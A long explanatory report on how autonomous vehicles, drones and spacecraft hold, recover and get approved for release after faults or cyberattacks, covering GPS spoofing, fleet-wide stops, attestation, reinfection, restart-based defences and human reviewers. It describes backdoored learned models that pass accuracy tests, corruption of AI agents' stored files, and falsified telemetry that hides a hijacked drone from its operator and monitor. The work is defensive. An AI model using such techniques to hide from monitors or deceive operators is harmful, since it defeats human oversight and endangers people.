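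Regulators acted far beyond Wuhan. Three government agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, met officials from cities with driverless taxis and told them to carry out safety reviews, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). China also stopped issuing new permits. Companies therefore could not add driverless taxis to their fleets, start new trials or expand to other cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. These details come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. The review ended in late June, and by 23 July some cities were issuing permits again.

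Baidu's cars returned to Wuhan in stages. Residents saw them on the roads from early July, some with safety drivers, and in early August customers could book rides in three outer districts, which FintecDaily describes as having simpler roads and less traffic than the centre. Baidu has not published what it changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cars would now clear the road if they lost their connection again.

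A draft national standard for automated driving would require a car to respond sensibly using its own systems if communications become unreliable or remote assistance fails. For a car with working cameras and brakes on a ring road, that should normally mean driving to the hard shoulder or the next exit before it stops. The standard's drafters finished the version for approval on 16 June, according to the July commentary.

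### Stopping a fleet on purpose

If the cars stop whenever they lose contact with a central computer, an attacker can stop them by disabling that computer or its network connection, without taking control of any car. A false alarm sent to every car, or a genuine stop command from a stolen operator account, could have the same effect. Since August, Apollo Go's user agreement has listed hacking alongside network and power failures among the risks that passengers accept, according to FintecDaily.

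In 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis without hacking them, by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stayed where they were until someone removed the cones. This required a person at every car, whereas one attacker can stop all of them by exploiting a weakness in shared software or a shared network.

Holding position does much more harm when many cars stop at once. Suppose an operator has 20 recovery crews, and each needs 30 minutes to reach a stopped car and move it. The crews could clear 100 cars in two and a half hours, but 1,000 cars would take them 25 hours, and traffic jams would slow them further. A rule that counts each needless hold as a small, separate loss will therefore underestimate the harm of a simultaneous stop. An attacker can also increase that harm by choosing rush hour or the roads around a hospital.

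Designers can make this attack less rewarding by matching the response to the evidence. A lost connection is weak evidence that a car's software has changed, since tunnels and ordinary network faults also interrupt connections. If the car's sensors still agree with one another, it can drive to a safe stopping place and wait there. An immediate stop is more appropriate when the brakes behave unexpectedly or the car can no longer detect what is around it.

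Making holds harder to trigger may let a compromised car keep moving for longer. An attacker could take over its software and then cut the connection so that nobody can intervene remotely. Limiting the permitted movement reduces this risk. A separate recovery controller could let the car drive slowly for a few hundred metres to the roadside but not continue its trip.

Operators should protect the command that stops the whole fleet as carefully as the one that releases it. Staff need it when they discover a dangerous fault, but an intruder could use it to block a city. Requiring two people to confirm the command from separate accounts would help, though it would cause a short delay in a real emergency.

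Some attackers want a drone to hold position because one that circles the same point is easier to track, capture or shoot down than one that keeps changing course. If its designers always use the same height and radius, anyone who has watched it circle once can predict where it will fly the next time it holds.

### When a craft on hold is moving

An attacker can also move a vehicle while it is still trying to hold position. A hovering drone compares its reported position with the point where it is supposed to stay, then flies in whichever direction reduces the difference. If counterfeit satellite signals make the reported position drift east at half a metre per second, the flight controller moves the drone west at the same speed. The operator's map shows a stationary drone, but after ten minutes it is 300 metres from where it started.

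In 2012, a University of Texas at Austin team led by Todd Humphreys demonstrated the vertical version at White Sands, New Mexico. They broadcast counterfeit satellite signals at a small hovering helicopter drone. The false readings made it descend, as in the survey drone example, and a safety pilot took over before it hit the ground. Although the test was staged, it is stronger evidence than a simulation because it used real transmissions and a real aircraft.

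Slow deception is hard to detect with motion sensors alone. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, so they register almost nothing once a drone is drifting steadily. A drone that takes 50 seconds to reach half a metre per second accelerates at only 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity. Errors in a cheap accelerometer can be larger than that.

A downward-facing camera provides a better check, because the ground moves across the picture when the drone drifts. A ship can compare its satellite position with radar bearings to fixed landmarks, and a parked car can check that its wheels have not turned. The approver should see these measurements separately. If the software combines them with the false satellite position and shows only a single dot on a map, the dot may be wrong and the approver may not see the correct measurement.

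A multirotor that ignores satellite navigation and has no other way to measure its position can stay level and hold its height, but it drifts with the wind. In a wind of 5 metres per second, it could drift 1.5 kilometres during a five-minute hold. A drone whose position is in doubt should therefore land soon if its camera shows clear ground. Once it is down with its motors off, false position readings cannot move it.

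### When a spacecraft cannot wait for the ground

Most spacecraft can wait longer than any drone. In safe mode, a spacecraft typically switches off instruments it does not need, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth. It keeps moving along its orbit without engine power, so engineers can spend days studying the fault, provided nothing important happens in the meantime.

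NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its Pluto flyby. Its main computer had overloaded while compressing images and storing the flyby commands at the same time. Onboard software switched to the backup computer, and controllers regained contact after about 80 minutes. NASA traced the problem to a timing flaw in the commands and found no fault in the hardware or software. The probe returned to planned science operations on 7 July. It lost some observations, but none essential to the mission's main goals.

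On the day of New Horizons' flyby, even an instant human decision would have come too late. Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way, so controllers would have needed about nine hours to learn of a fault and get a reply to the spacecraft. At roughly 14 kilometres per second, it would have travelled about 450,000 kilometres in that time, and it could not brake or turn around for another attempt.

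The mission's engineers had therefore prepared different settings for the days around closest approach. If a fault occurred then, the onboard software was to correct what it could and rejoin the planned sequence of observations instead of waiting for Earth. In the earlier formula, the loss from each minute on hold was far higher than usual during this period. This is a clear case of conditional return because the engineers changed the rule in advance and for a limited time.

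Cassini, another NASA probe, needed a similar exception when it reached Saturn in 2004. It had to fire its main engine for about an hour and a half to enter orbit, and a long interruption could have let it fly past the planet. Its software could switch to a spare engine and continue the burn without approval from the ground.

These exceptions protected the missions against faults, but the same settings could also help an attacker who had altered the stored commands, because the spacecraft would try to resume the altered sequence after every interruption. A brief critical event is also an attractive time to attack because its date is often public. Engineers who suspend the usual wait should therefore verify the stored commands while the spacecraft can still hold, and restore the normal settings as soon as the event ends.

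### Working on without the link

Designers sometimes have options other than a hold or a full return. On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disrupted the KA-SAT satellite internet network of the US company Viasat. They entered through a misconfigured remote-access device, reached the part of the network used to manage customers' modems, and sent commands that overwrote data in the modems' memory, knocking tens of thousands of them offline across Europe. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States later attributed the attack to Russia.

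The German manufacturer Enercon, which used the network to monitor wind turbines, lost remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 of them, with a combined capacity of around 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating electricity in automatic mode because controllers in each turbine adjust the blades, turn the machine into the wind and shut it down if local sensors detect a dangerous condition. Staff used the satellite link to supervise the turbines remotely, but the turbines could run from moment to moment without it.

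Shutting down the turbines would have removed a large amount of generating capacity during an attack and would not have repaired any modems. Fully normal operation was also impossible, because staff could not see faults or restart a stopped turbine remotely. Keeping the turbines running under local control avoided the loss of capacity, but staff still lacked remote monitoring and restart while technicians restored communications over the following weeks.

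This is unusually good evidence because the cyberattack was real and affected thousands of machines. But the attackers disabled the modems, and the turbines' controllers kept working. If malicious code had reached those controllers, continuing to generate power could have damaged the turbines or endangered maintenance crews. A disabled modem does not by itself show how far the attackers got, so an operator needs separate evidence that the machine it connects can be trusted.

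Moving vehicles can use the same approach only for limited tasks. Unlike a wind turbine, a car soon meets roadworks, police officers or blocked junctions that may require a remote operator's help. A driverless taxi that has lost its connection should therefore finish a short drive to a safe stop and take no new passengers. The survey drone could photograph the rest of one field and land, if its software is intact and its position sensors give consistent readings. The longer any machine works without supervision, the more likely an ordinary fault is to go unnoticed, so the rules should also set a deadline for it to stop or regain contact.

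## Checking that a system is clean, and preventing reinfection

A deadline limits how long a suspect machine works unsupervised, but someone still has to check whether it is clean. In the National Academies' *Recoverability as a First-Class Security Objective* (2018), the record of a US workshop, Richard Danzig of Johns Hopkins University observes that it is harder to tell when a cyberattack is over than when a hurricane is. An attacker who seems to have left may only have changed approach.

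Suppose the survey drone is grounded because its operator suspects that somebody altered its flight software. Before returning it to service, the operator needs evidence that the intruder's code is gone and that the route it came in by is closed. Most verification technology deals with the code, but reinfection usually happens because the route is still open.

### Checks that start in the hardware

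A program's report about itself cannot be trusted if an intruder has rewritten the program. Engineers therefore begin checks with a root of trust, a small component that software cannot alter, such as a security chip or code in read-only memory. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers firmware, the low-level software stored in a device's own chips. It recommends that manufacturers protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that happen anyway, and provide a way to recover quickly and securely.

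Detection often relies on measured start-up. Before each piece of software runs, the piece before it calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. The security chip then updates a register:

new value = hash(old value, followed by the hash of the next component).

Software can add to this register but cannot set it to an arbitrary value. If altered flight software loads, its fingerprint goes into the register before the software runs, and the software cannot remove it.

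In an attestation, an outside computer sends the drone a random number. The chip signs the register's value together with that number, using a key that never leaves the chip. The outside computer then compares the value with the one approved software would produce. The random number prevents malicious code from replaying an answer it recorded before the attack.

The register describes only what was loaded at start-up, so it doesn't change if an attacker breaks in an hour later through a flaw in the radio software. The attacker may not even need to add code. *Chameleon* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) studies attacks that make a vehicle run its approved instructions in an order their programmers never intended. Restarting the drone just before the attestation helps, because the restart clears the working memory and the new measurements describe what is about to run.

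An attestation from the main processor may also not cover other parts of the machine. TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks* notes that a hard disk controller can have its own processor and firmware, and may need its own root of trust. The same could apply to a drone's radio, camera and motor controllers. A drone receiving counterfeit satellite signals can pass all of these checks, because its software is intact and only the readings are false.

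Restarts can also damage the evidence. *AMORT-V1* (2026) describes an attestation scheme for industrial controllers in which each report carries a sequence number, so that a missing report leaves a gap. A controller that restarts from out-of-date records may reuse a number, which hides the gap, or reuse a key it has disclosed, which lets someone else send reports in its name. To prevent this, the controller can keep the count in a hardware counter that only goes up, or begin a new series and record where the old one ended. With a new series, the verifying computer raises an error if reports from the old series are missing, and can flag a device that restarts too often. An approver should treat missing reports as a reason to continue the hold, because they may cover the minutes when the attacker was active.

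### Restoring from a trusted image

When technicians doubt the software, they can erase it and reinstall it from a trusted image. Nelson and colleagues base their guidance on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which calls for organisations to verify backups before using them and restored systems before confirming normal operation.

The backup used to restore a system has to be stored where the intruder could not reach it. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which an attacker corrupts an AI agent's stored files. Two kinds of backup reversed ordinary corruption, but only backups in protected storage survived when the attack also destroyed the agent's own copies. Restoring from protected storage reproduced the files exactly after all eight attacks tested.

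In the main series of tests, each successful restoration also deleted one legitimate update, which the researchers had deliberately made after the backup. A drone operator could lose a no-fly zone added the day before in the same way. Someone then has to reapply the legitimate changes without reapplying the attacker's.

The trusted image used to restore a system may itself be unsafe. A digital signature shows who approved the software, but approved software can still contain malicious code or an exploitable flaw. In 2020, investigators found that intruders had inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' network-management software before the company signed and distributed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed an infected update. Reinstalling that version would have restored the backdoor, even though the software would have passed a signature check.

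An old image may also contain a flaw that attackers have learned to exploit since engineers approved it. Designers can make a machine refuse images below a minimum version number, but the operator then needs a repaired image before the machine can return to service.

### Settings, maps, keys and learned models

A drone with intact software can still fly into a building if someone has changed its minimum altitude. Technicians should therefore compare settings and maps with signed copies held elsewhere. This detects tampering with the stored files, but not mistakes in the approved version or changes on the ground since it was approved, such as a new crane.

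Copying a key leaves no mark on it, so after a suspected intrusion it is safer to replace the drone's passwords and cryptographic keys without trying to establish whether anyone took them. If technicians install new keys while the intruder still has access, the intruder can copy those too. Restoring an old image can also bring back passwords that the operator had withdrawn.

Learned models, such as the neural network that recognises people in a camera image, are the hardest to check. A hash can confirm that nobody has changed the model since its developers approved it, but someone may have tampered with its training. Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, note that attackers can design a backdoored model to keep its standard performance, so it may still pass ordinary accuracy tests. In their simulated surveillance mission, a command centre gives ground robots and an AI agent "bait tasks"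 with known answers, such as finding an object that the defenders planted. If a robot's trust score falls too low, an encrypted command starts a reinstallation, and cryptographic signatures verify the result. For the AI agent, the defenders check the training scripts and their software dependencies, then retrain the model on trusted data.

Bait tasks test a model's behaviour directly, which a hash cannot do. But a model that misbehaves only when a particular pattern appears on a roof will pass every task that lacks the pattern. If the developers have a copy from before the suspected tampering, restoring it is probably safer than trying to test the suspect model thoroughly.

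### Why an intruder can come back after a restart

Restarting or reinstalling a system does not repair the flaw that let the intruder in. If the survey drone's radio software accepts a malformed message that gives an attacker control, it will still accept that message even after a clean restart.

Gijsen, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks*, measured this cycle of restart and reinfection on a deliberately vulnerable web application. Their software, developed at TNO, watches for a suspicious sequence of steps, then discards the affected copy of the application and starts a clean one. They ran two types of attack ten times each, with two rounds per run. Detection took 3.2 seconds on average for one type and 3.8 for the other, and replacement took 9.1 and 9.6 seconds. Every restart removed the malicious code, but every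 second-round attack still succeeded because nobody had repaired the application. The researchers conclude that attacker and defender could continue like this indefinitely.

The experiment also exposed a weakness in the alarms. The software ignored repeats of the same attack technique for 60 seconds, to keep the threat level from climbing without limit. A returning attacker would often use the same technique, so the defence was least sensitive just after a recovery. After five restarts, the underlying platform also began to delay further ones, which is unhelpful during an attack, though sensible when a program keeps crashing.

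With enough spare copies, a service can keep running despite repeated compromise. In the researchers' mathematical model of four copies, an average of at least three-quarters of the copies stayed clean and running in every scenario examined. When the attacker needed a minute to compromise a copy and 15 seconds to spread to the next, the software had to check for infection about every 3 seconds. When the first compromise took ten minutes, checking every 18 seconds was enough. The survey drone, by contrast, has only one flight controller and cannot discard it in mid-air.

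### How much closing the entry point helps

Suppose an attacker keeps trying to get into the released drone and succeeds on average once every 10 hours. If successes are equally likely at any moment, the chance of at least one within t hours is

1 − e^(−t/10).

For 24 hours this is 1 − e^(−2.4), or about 91 per cent. A flawless clean-up that leaves the entry point open therefore has less than a one in ten chance of lasting a day. Blocking some of the successful attacks lowers the rate:

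| Share of successful attacks that the repair blocks | Average time between successes | Chance of reinfection within 24 hours | Chance within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 91% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 20 hours | 70% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 100 hours | 21% | 81% |
| 99% | 1,000 hours | 2.4% | 15% |

A system with a repair that blocks nine attacks in ten is likely to stay clean for the first day, but much less likely to stay clean for a week. Closing the entry point completely would reduce the chance of reinfection through it to zero, but the operator can rarely be certain that it is fully closed. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the repair does nothing, and it otherwise works perfectly, the chance of reinfection within 24 hours is about 9 per cent.

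Assuming a steady rate makes the defender's position look better than it is, because an attacker who has broken in once knows how to get in and may return within seconds, as in TNO's experiment.

A repair can stop the original attack without closing the entry point, so testing it only against that attack is not enough. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack and repair software with flaws that were not public. In 92 of the 524 intervals when the first exploit no longer worked (18 per cent), another exploit did. The intervals were not independent, and some captured unfinished work, so the figure is not a failure rate for finished patches.

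The same researchers test their checks by running them on the vulnerable software, a reference repair, the submitted repair and a version that no longer works. A security check should distinguish the vulnerable version from the repaired one, and a functional check should reject the broken version. Without that functional check, a "repair" that disables the drone's radio would count as a complete success.

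### Protection by frequent restarts

Some researchers accept that the attacker will get back in and try to ensure that the attacker never has enough time to cause a crash. Fardin Abdi and colleagues at the University of Illinois published an early version of this approach, ReSecure, in 2016. It needed custom hardware to run a backup controller during each restart. In *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017) designed a version for a single ordinary circuit board and a separate timer.

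Each cycle begins with a restart from read-only memory. The board keeps its network and other outside connections closed so nobody can interfere, and a recovery controller steers the machine. Meanwhile, the software calculates a safe window, which is how long the machine could stay safe even if an attacker had full control. The board sends this time to the timer, which accepts only one setting per cycle. The board then opens its connections and hands over to the normal controller. When the time runs out, the timer forces another restart, whatever the software is doing.

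The calculation must cover both δ, the time until the next restart, and r, the time that restart takes. The window is safe if no sequence of commands could bring the machine to a forbidden state within δ + r, and if the recovery controller could return it to a stable region from any state it could be in at the end of that time. If no window meets these conditions because the machine is too close to danger, the connections stay closed and the recovery controller keeps controlling the machine.

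*Securing Real-Time Internet-of-Things* (2017) illustrates the sequence with a drone. An attacker takes over after the second restart and flies the drone towards the edge of its safe zone. The timer runs out before the drone gets there, and the recovery controller brings it back.

Abdi and colleagues tested the design on a small two-rotor laboratory helicopter that had to avoid hitting the surface beneath it. They also connected the same controller to a simulated warehouse whose temperature had to stay between 20 and 30°C.

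| | Laboratory helicopter | Simulated warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safe window | 1.23 seconds | 6,235 seconds (about 1 hour 44 minutes) |
| Restart time | 0.39 seconds, measured | 10 seconds, assumed |
| Share of time the normal controller was available | 64.3% | 99.9% |

The difference arises because a building warms slowly even with every heater on, while a helicopter can hit the ground in about a second. In the harshest test, malicious code switched off the rotors as soon as the connections opened. The helicopter never hit the ground, but it made no progress along its path because its controller spent most of the time restarting and recovering.

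This is an extreme form of automatic return. The board resumes operation every few seconds or hours without anyone confirming that the entry point is closed, and no person could approve a restart every 1.23 seconds. The guarantee covers only physical damage, so an intruder could still copy data during each window. The guarantee also depends on a sound image, a timer that the attacker cannot reach and accurate sensor readings, so jamming or counterfeit signals would invalidate it.

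Restarts on a fixed schedule, without calculated windows, are less reliable. Abdi and colleagues give a formula for the chance of damage when a system restarts every δ hours. If the attacker's success rate λ is constant, the chance of getting through one interval unharmed is e^(−λδ), so the chance of getting through k intervals is e^(−λδk), the same as without restarts. In the earlier example, restarting the drone every hour would leave the 91 per cent unchanged and only shorten each intruder's stay, to about half an hour on average.

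Scheduled restarts help if an attack needs more uninterrupted time than the time between restarts. They can increase the risk if attacks are most likely to succeed soon after start-up, since every restart repeats that period. Abdi and colleagues give an example of this problem and reduce the risk by shuffling the software's tasks after each restart, so that an attack prepared for one cycle may not work in the next.

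*A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) compares several later designs that develop the idea of variation. One, called YOLO ("You Only Live Once"), restarts periodically and varies its software each time. Another, BFT++, runs several differently built copies of the controller, so that an exploit that works on one crashes another. The crash signals the attack, and a protected backup restores the copies. In the worst case this takes four control cycles, or 80 milliseconds for a controller that issues 50 commands a second, like the helicopter's. The framework also assumes that nobody is feeding the sensors false signals.

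Salehi and Pattabiraman argue that an attacker can exploit a restarted component just as before, and that an identical backup has the same flaw. In Chameleon, they divide a vehicle's software into sections and train a small neural network to imitate each one. When a monitor detects an attack, the matching network replaces the compromised section for the rest of the journey. The original exploit is unlikely to work on the network, because it accepts only a fixed number of values and so cannot receive an oversized message.

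In simulation, the vehicle completed all five missions under attack, ending 7.8 metres from its destination on average, within the researchers' limit of 10 metres. An earlier method that substitutes default values missed by 48.2 metres on average and failed all five. The replacement did little harm when there was no attack, with an average error of 5.4 metres over ten missions. On real vehicles, the researchers measured only how much the defence added to the processor's work, which was about 8.5 per cent. Five simulated missions with one type of flaw are weak evidence, and the design still relies on an attack detector. But of the approaches tested on vehicles here, it comes closest to closing the entry point in flight, before anyone has written a patch.

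### The Spirit rover's repeated restarts

In January 2004, NASA's Mars rover Spirit restarted repeatedly because its automatic restarts did not remove the software fault that triggered them. No attacker was involved.

On 21 January, less than three weeks after landing, the rover stopped communicating normally. Its flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, had accumulated so many files that the list of them no longer fitted in the working memory reserved for it. The computer reset itself, tried to read the same files on starting up, ran out of memory again and reset. It reset more than 60 times in about three days. The cycle also kept the rover awake at night, which drained its batteries.

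Each restart loaded the right program. An attestation of that program would probably have shown nothing wrong, because the problem was in the stored data and in how the approved software handled it. Reinstalling the same image again would have changed nothing.

Engineers broke Spirit's restart cycle on 24 January by commanding the rover to start without using its flash memory. This made it stable enough to examine, and they cleared the files and returned it to scientific work in early February. Human intervention was decisive because the engineers tried something different from what had already failed. Designers could program part of that response in advance. After several failed starts, a drone could load a minimal system that ignores stored routes, maps and logs, and then wait for help. Further restarts would then not load any malicious data an attacker had hidden in those files.

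### When one error releases the whole fleet

Spirit's twin rover, Opportunity, landed on the other side of Mars while engineers were still rescuing Spirit. It ran the same software, so it could have failed in the same way once enough files had built up. The engineers could protect it because Spirit had failed first. If a whole fleet restarts at once, engineers don't get a warning from one machine before the others are at risk.

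Suppose an operator has 20 compromised drones, and an automatic release check misses the compromise 10 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, it wrongly releases two drones on average, and the chance that it releases all 20 is negligible. But identical drones with identical malicious code usually produce the same result. If all 20 get the same result, there is a 10 per cent chance that the check releases all of them and a 90 per cent chance that it releases none. The average is still two, but 20 compromised drones in the air together may do far more than ten times the harm of two.

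In July 2024 a bug in a check of this kind let the security company CrowdStrike send a defective data file to Windows computers around the world that ran its software. About 8.5 million computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Again there was no attacker, but someone who found a comparable bug in a fleet's release check could wait to use it until every vehicle was on hold.

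Sharing software has advantages too. At the National Academies workshop, Danzig noted that reliance on the same cloud providers may create a monoculture, but also gives small companies security they could not otherwise afford. One well-tested release check is probably better than 20 improvised ones, and one patch can fix the same vulnerability in every drone. Operators could keep much of this benefit while building each drone's software slightly differently, as BFT++ does with its controllers, but they would then need a separate set of expected attestation values for each drone.

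Human review reduces the errors it shares with the automatic check only if the reviewer has other evidence. Suppose the automatic check misses 10 per cent of compromised drones, 8 per cent because their telemetry (the data they send about themselves) is false and 2 per cent because the software misreads accurate telemetry. A person who studies the same telemetry and catches half of the misreadings lowers the total only to 9 per cent. Twenty reviewers, one for each drone, would do no better because they would all see the same false data.

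If the person instead has evidence from outside the drone that catches half of all the missed compromises, the total falls to 5 per cent. A technician could get such evidence by removing a drone's memory chip and reading it on a separate machine. Nobody has to do this for every drone. If the malicious code reached all 20, a thorough examination of one should find it. If it reached only three, a random sample of five has a 60 per cent chance of including at least one of them, so the operator would still need a reason to trust the other 15.

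## How fast and how accurate human approval is

A technician who reads a drone's memory chip on a separate machine may need hours, while a remote operator facing a queue of stopped cars has minutes at most for each. The earlier calculations assumed that a person misses 5 per cent of compromised systems, but there is little evidence for any particular figure. Researchers have run a handful of simulated attacks with human operators, many of them in the US military. They have mostly studied how people respond to an alarm, which is a different task from deciding whether to release a system.

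### Drone pilots at Creech Air Force Base

In late 2014, researchers from the University of Virginia and the Georgia Tech Research Institute attacked their own surveillance drone in flight over Georgia. They changed its waypoints, added errors to its satellite position and took control of its camera. Alongside these tests, the University of Virginia and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, ran tabletop simulations of similar attacks with active military drone pilots at Creech, the base where malware had kept returning to ground computers in 2011.

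Barry Horowitz, who led the research, describes the exercises in *Cybersecurity for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Missions*, an article for AFCEA, a US association of military communications specialists. A monitor detected the attacks automatically and suggested ways to restore the aircraft. For example, the pilot could reset an altered waypoint or switch from satellite navigation to inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's own motion sensors. Inertial navigation is less accurate, but counterfeit satellite signals do not affect it.

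The pilots found the detection useful, but some reacted in ways the researchers had not expected. One would still have ended the mission, because parts of the attack might not have appeared yet. Another said talking to a cybersecurity expert in real time would greatly reduce the worry of deciding with too little knowledge. A third was concerned that an attacker could target the monitor itself and so push the pilot into a counterproductive decision.

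Ending the mission would have been correct only if the repair was incomplete, and the alert alone was not enough to tell whether it was. Calling an expert would help, but a hovering drone with a low battery may not be able to wait for one.

The researchers anticipated the third pilot's concern. The monitor that flew in Georgia ran on three computer boards from different manufacturers, with three operating systems and three versions of the monitoring software. It compared the boards' outputs to find a corrupted one, and every few seconds it randomly chose which board was in control. Each monitoring function needed only 300 to 500 lines of code, which engineers can inspect far more thoroughly than a whole autopilot. These measures make a false alert less likely, but pilots need to know about them to be reassured.

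Horowitz gives no response times and does not say how many pilots took part. *Security Engineering Project*, the project's technical report by Horowitz, Beling and colleagues (2015), has a separate part on human factors, but the public version omits it and readers have to request it from the US government. The published account therefore gives reasons pilots might hesitate but does not show how long they did. Elsewhere the report lists what an operator has to weigh after an alert, including whether to send a replacement aircraft, the consequences of a wrong decision, and whether to keep watching the attacker to learn what they want.

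### Thirty-two officers and a ground vehicle

*Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) provides figures on accuracy from a later experiment. Thirty-two Air Force officers operated an unmanned ground vehicle in eight simulated scenarios. The monitor, again called Sentinel, sometimes raised a false alarm and sometimes missed a real attack. The researchers assessed how desirable each officer's response was and how long it took.

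When Sentinel raised a false alarm, the researchers rated 95.3 per cent of the responses as highly desirable. When it missed an attack, the responses varied widely, with 17.2 per cent rated as less desirable and 21.9 per cent classed as over-reliance on the system. These percentages correspond to 61, 11 and 14 out of 64 responses, which would mean each officer faced two scenarios of each kind. With so few responses, the true rate of highly desirable responses to false alarms could plausibly be as low as 87 per cent.

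During the missed attacks, the officers became more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. They also became suspicious when an attack and an alert occurred together, but not when an alert occurred without an attack. In *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, a doctoral dissertation that appears to cover the same experiment, Gay describes the alert as a catalyst that leads operators to search more widely.

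However, more suspicion went with worse performance. Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Operator Suspicion and Decision Responses to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Ground Vehicle Systems*, found the same relationship for response quality alone. Confusing scenarios may have caused both the suspicion and the poor decisions, so this correlation does not show that approvers should be more trusting. The dissertation also reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which taken literally means that suspicious officers were faster, but the 2019 paper associates suspicion with slower responses. The difference may come from how the researchers scored time.

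For a release, the missed attacks are more relevant than the false alarms. After a repair the monitor usually shows no alarm, and the approver has to notice if it is wrong. The officers found that much harder than dealing with a false alarm. An approver would probably look harder than they did, knowing that an attack has taken place. Even so, a miss rate of 5 per cent now looks optimistic for someone who depends on the monitor. In the earlier table, a person who missed 20 per cent of compromised systems added nothing to a check that missed the same share.

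### Twelve scenarios for Air Force pilots

The University of Virginia's next experiment used pilots from the Air Force Institute of Technology. The researchers planned for up to 24. Each pilot would search for casualties with one or two simulated drones and choose how to recover when something went wrong.

The 2018 plan in *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* varied ten factors with two settings each. Besides attacks and alerts, these included battery level, how much of the area the pilot had already searched, the distance from home, and whether Sentinel reported how often similar attacks had happened before. Testing every combination would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, scenarios. The researchers chose a Plackett-Burman design, which needs only 12 to estimate the separate effect of each factor, but these estimates are mixed with the effects of factors acting in combination.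 The design could show whether a low battery changes pilots' choices in general, but not cleanly show whether a false alarm does more harm when the battery is low.

Three of the 12 scenarios had an attack and an alert, three had an attack that Sentinel missed, three had a false alarm, and three had neither an attack nor an alert. This balance separates the effect of an attack from the effect of an alert. It also means that half of Sentinel's alerts are false and that it misses half of the attacks, so a pilot who noticed this would be right to ignore it. The results would therefore be weak evidence of how people treat a monitor that is nearly always correct.

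The researchers examined which recovery each pilot chose and whether the pilot tried to confirm that it had worked. After every scenario, the pilots answered an online survey about their reasoning, their confidence and how they had weighed the quality of a recovery against the time it would take.

The published summary of the 2020 report, *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems*, contains no scores to test the project's hypothesis that a pilot and Sentinel together do better than either alone. The hypothesis may be true, but the different strengths of people and machines do not guarantee it. Suppose Sentinel recommends the best recovery in 90 cases out of 100. If the pilot corrects four of the ten bad recommendations but overrules eight good ones, the team gets 86 right, fewer than Sentinel alone. According to the summary, behaviour in a simulation may also differ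 from behaviour in a real control station.

### Where approvers go wrong

Over-reliance also occurs when people exchange messages with a system rather than just watch it. In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues studied 22 teams that photographed ground targets with a simulated drone over ten 40-minute missions. Each team had a human navigator and a human photographer, who believed that their pilot was a computer program. The pilot was actually a trained experimenter typing from another room with a restricted vocabulary. In some missions a display failed, and in others the pilot gave false information or took wrong actions.

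Demir and colleagues found that the teams coped better with the broken displays than with the misbehaving pilot, judging by how long they took to work out a new way of proceeding and carry it out. They suggest that strange behaviour takes longer to recognise than a display failure, and that the teams may have trusted the pilot too much and themselves too little. A compromised drone that reports a successful recovery is more like the misbehaving pilot than the broken display. The researchers also simulated an attacker hijacking the pilot in the final mission, but excluded it from this analysis because it happened only once.

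Frequent false alarms can lead reviewers to make the opposite mistake and dismiss real ones. Suppose 1 per cent of checks concern a compromised machine, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of those along with 5 per cent of clean machines. In 1,000 checks it raises about 59 alarms, of which nine are real. A reviewer who dismisses every alarm without reading it is then right 85 per cent of the time, and each dismissal that causes no harm strengthens the habit. Anthropic's reviewers, who sometimes dismissed correct warnings in spring 2026, handled a steady stream of flags. Gay's officers saw only a few false alarms each, so their good results may not last through months of routine work.

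Operators can check for this habit by mixing test cases with known answers into the reviewers' queue. Airports do the same by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. The test cases also give reviewers practice with cases they would otherwise almost never see.

Lack of practice is a serious problem even for professionals with extensive emergency training. Thirty pilots qualified on the Airbus A320, all trained to handle equipment faults, flew simulator scenarios in which attackers interfered with the collision warning system, the ground proximity warning and the instrument landing system. The attacks led to abandoned approaches, avoidance manoeuvres and diversions, and they increased the pilots' workload and distrust of their instruments. Some of those responses were reasonable precautions, since abandoning an approach is safer than landing with false guidance.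 But they show that experience with faults does not prepare pilots to handle an attack as routine. Horowitz similarly concluded from Creech that operators need training for rare attacks that require confident decisions.

Training does not help if the approver's screen shows false data. In the Georgia tests, a small computer on board the drone replaced its waypoints and sent it off course. Another at the ground station intercepted the drone's position reports and changed the coordinates, so the operator's map showed the drone on its planned route. The test director could see the deception only because the drone had a second radio link on a different frequency. The director's map showed the true position, the false one and the monitor's estimate.

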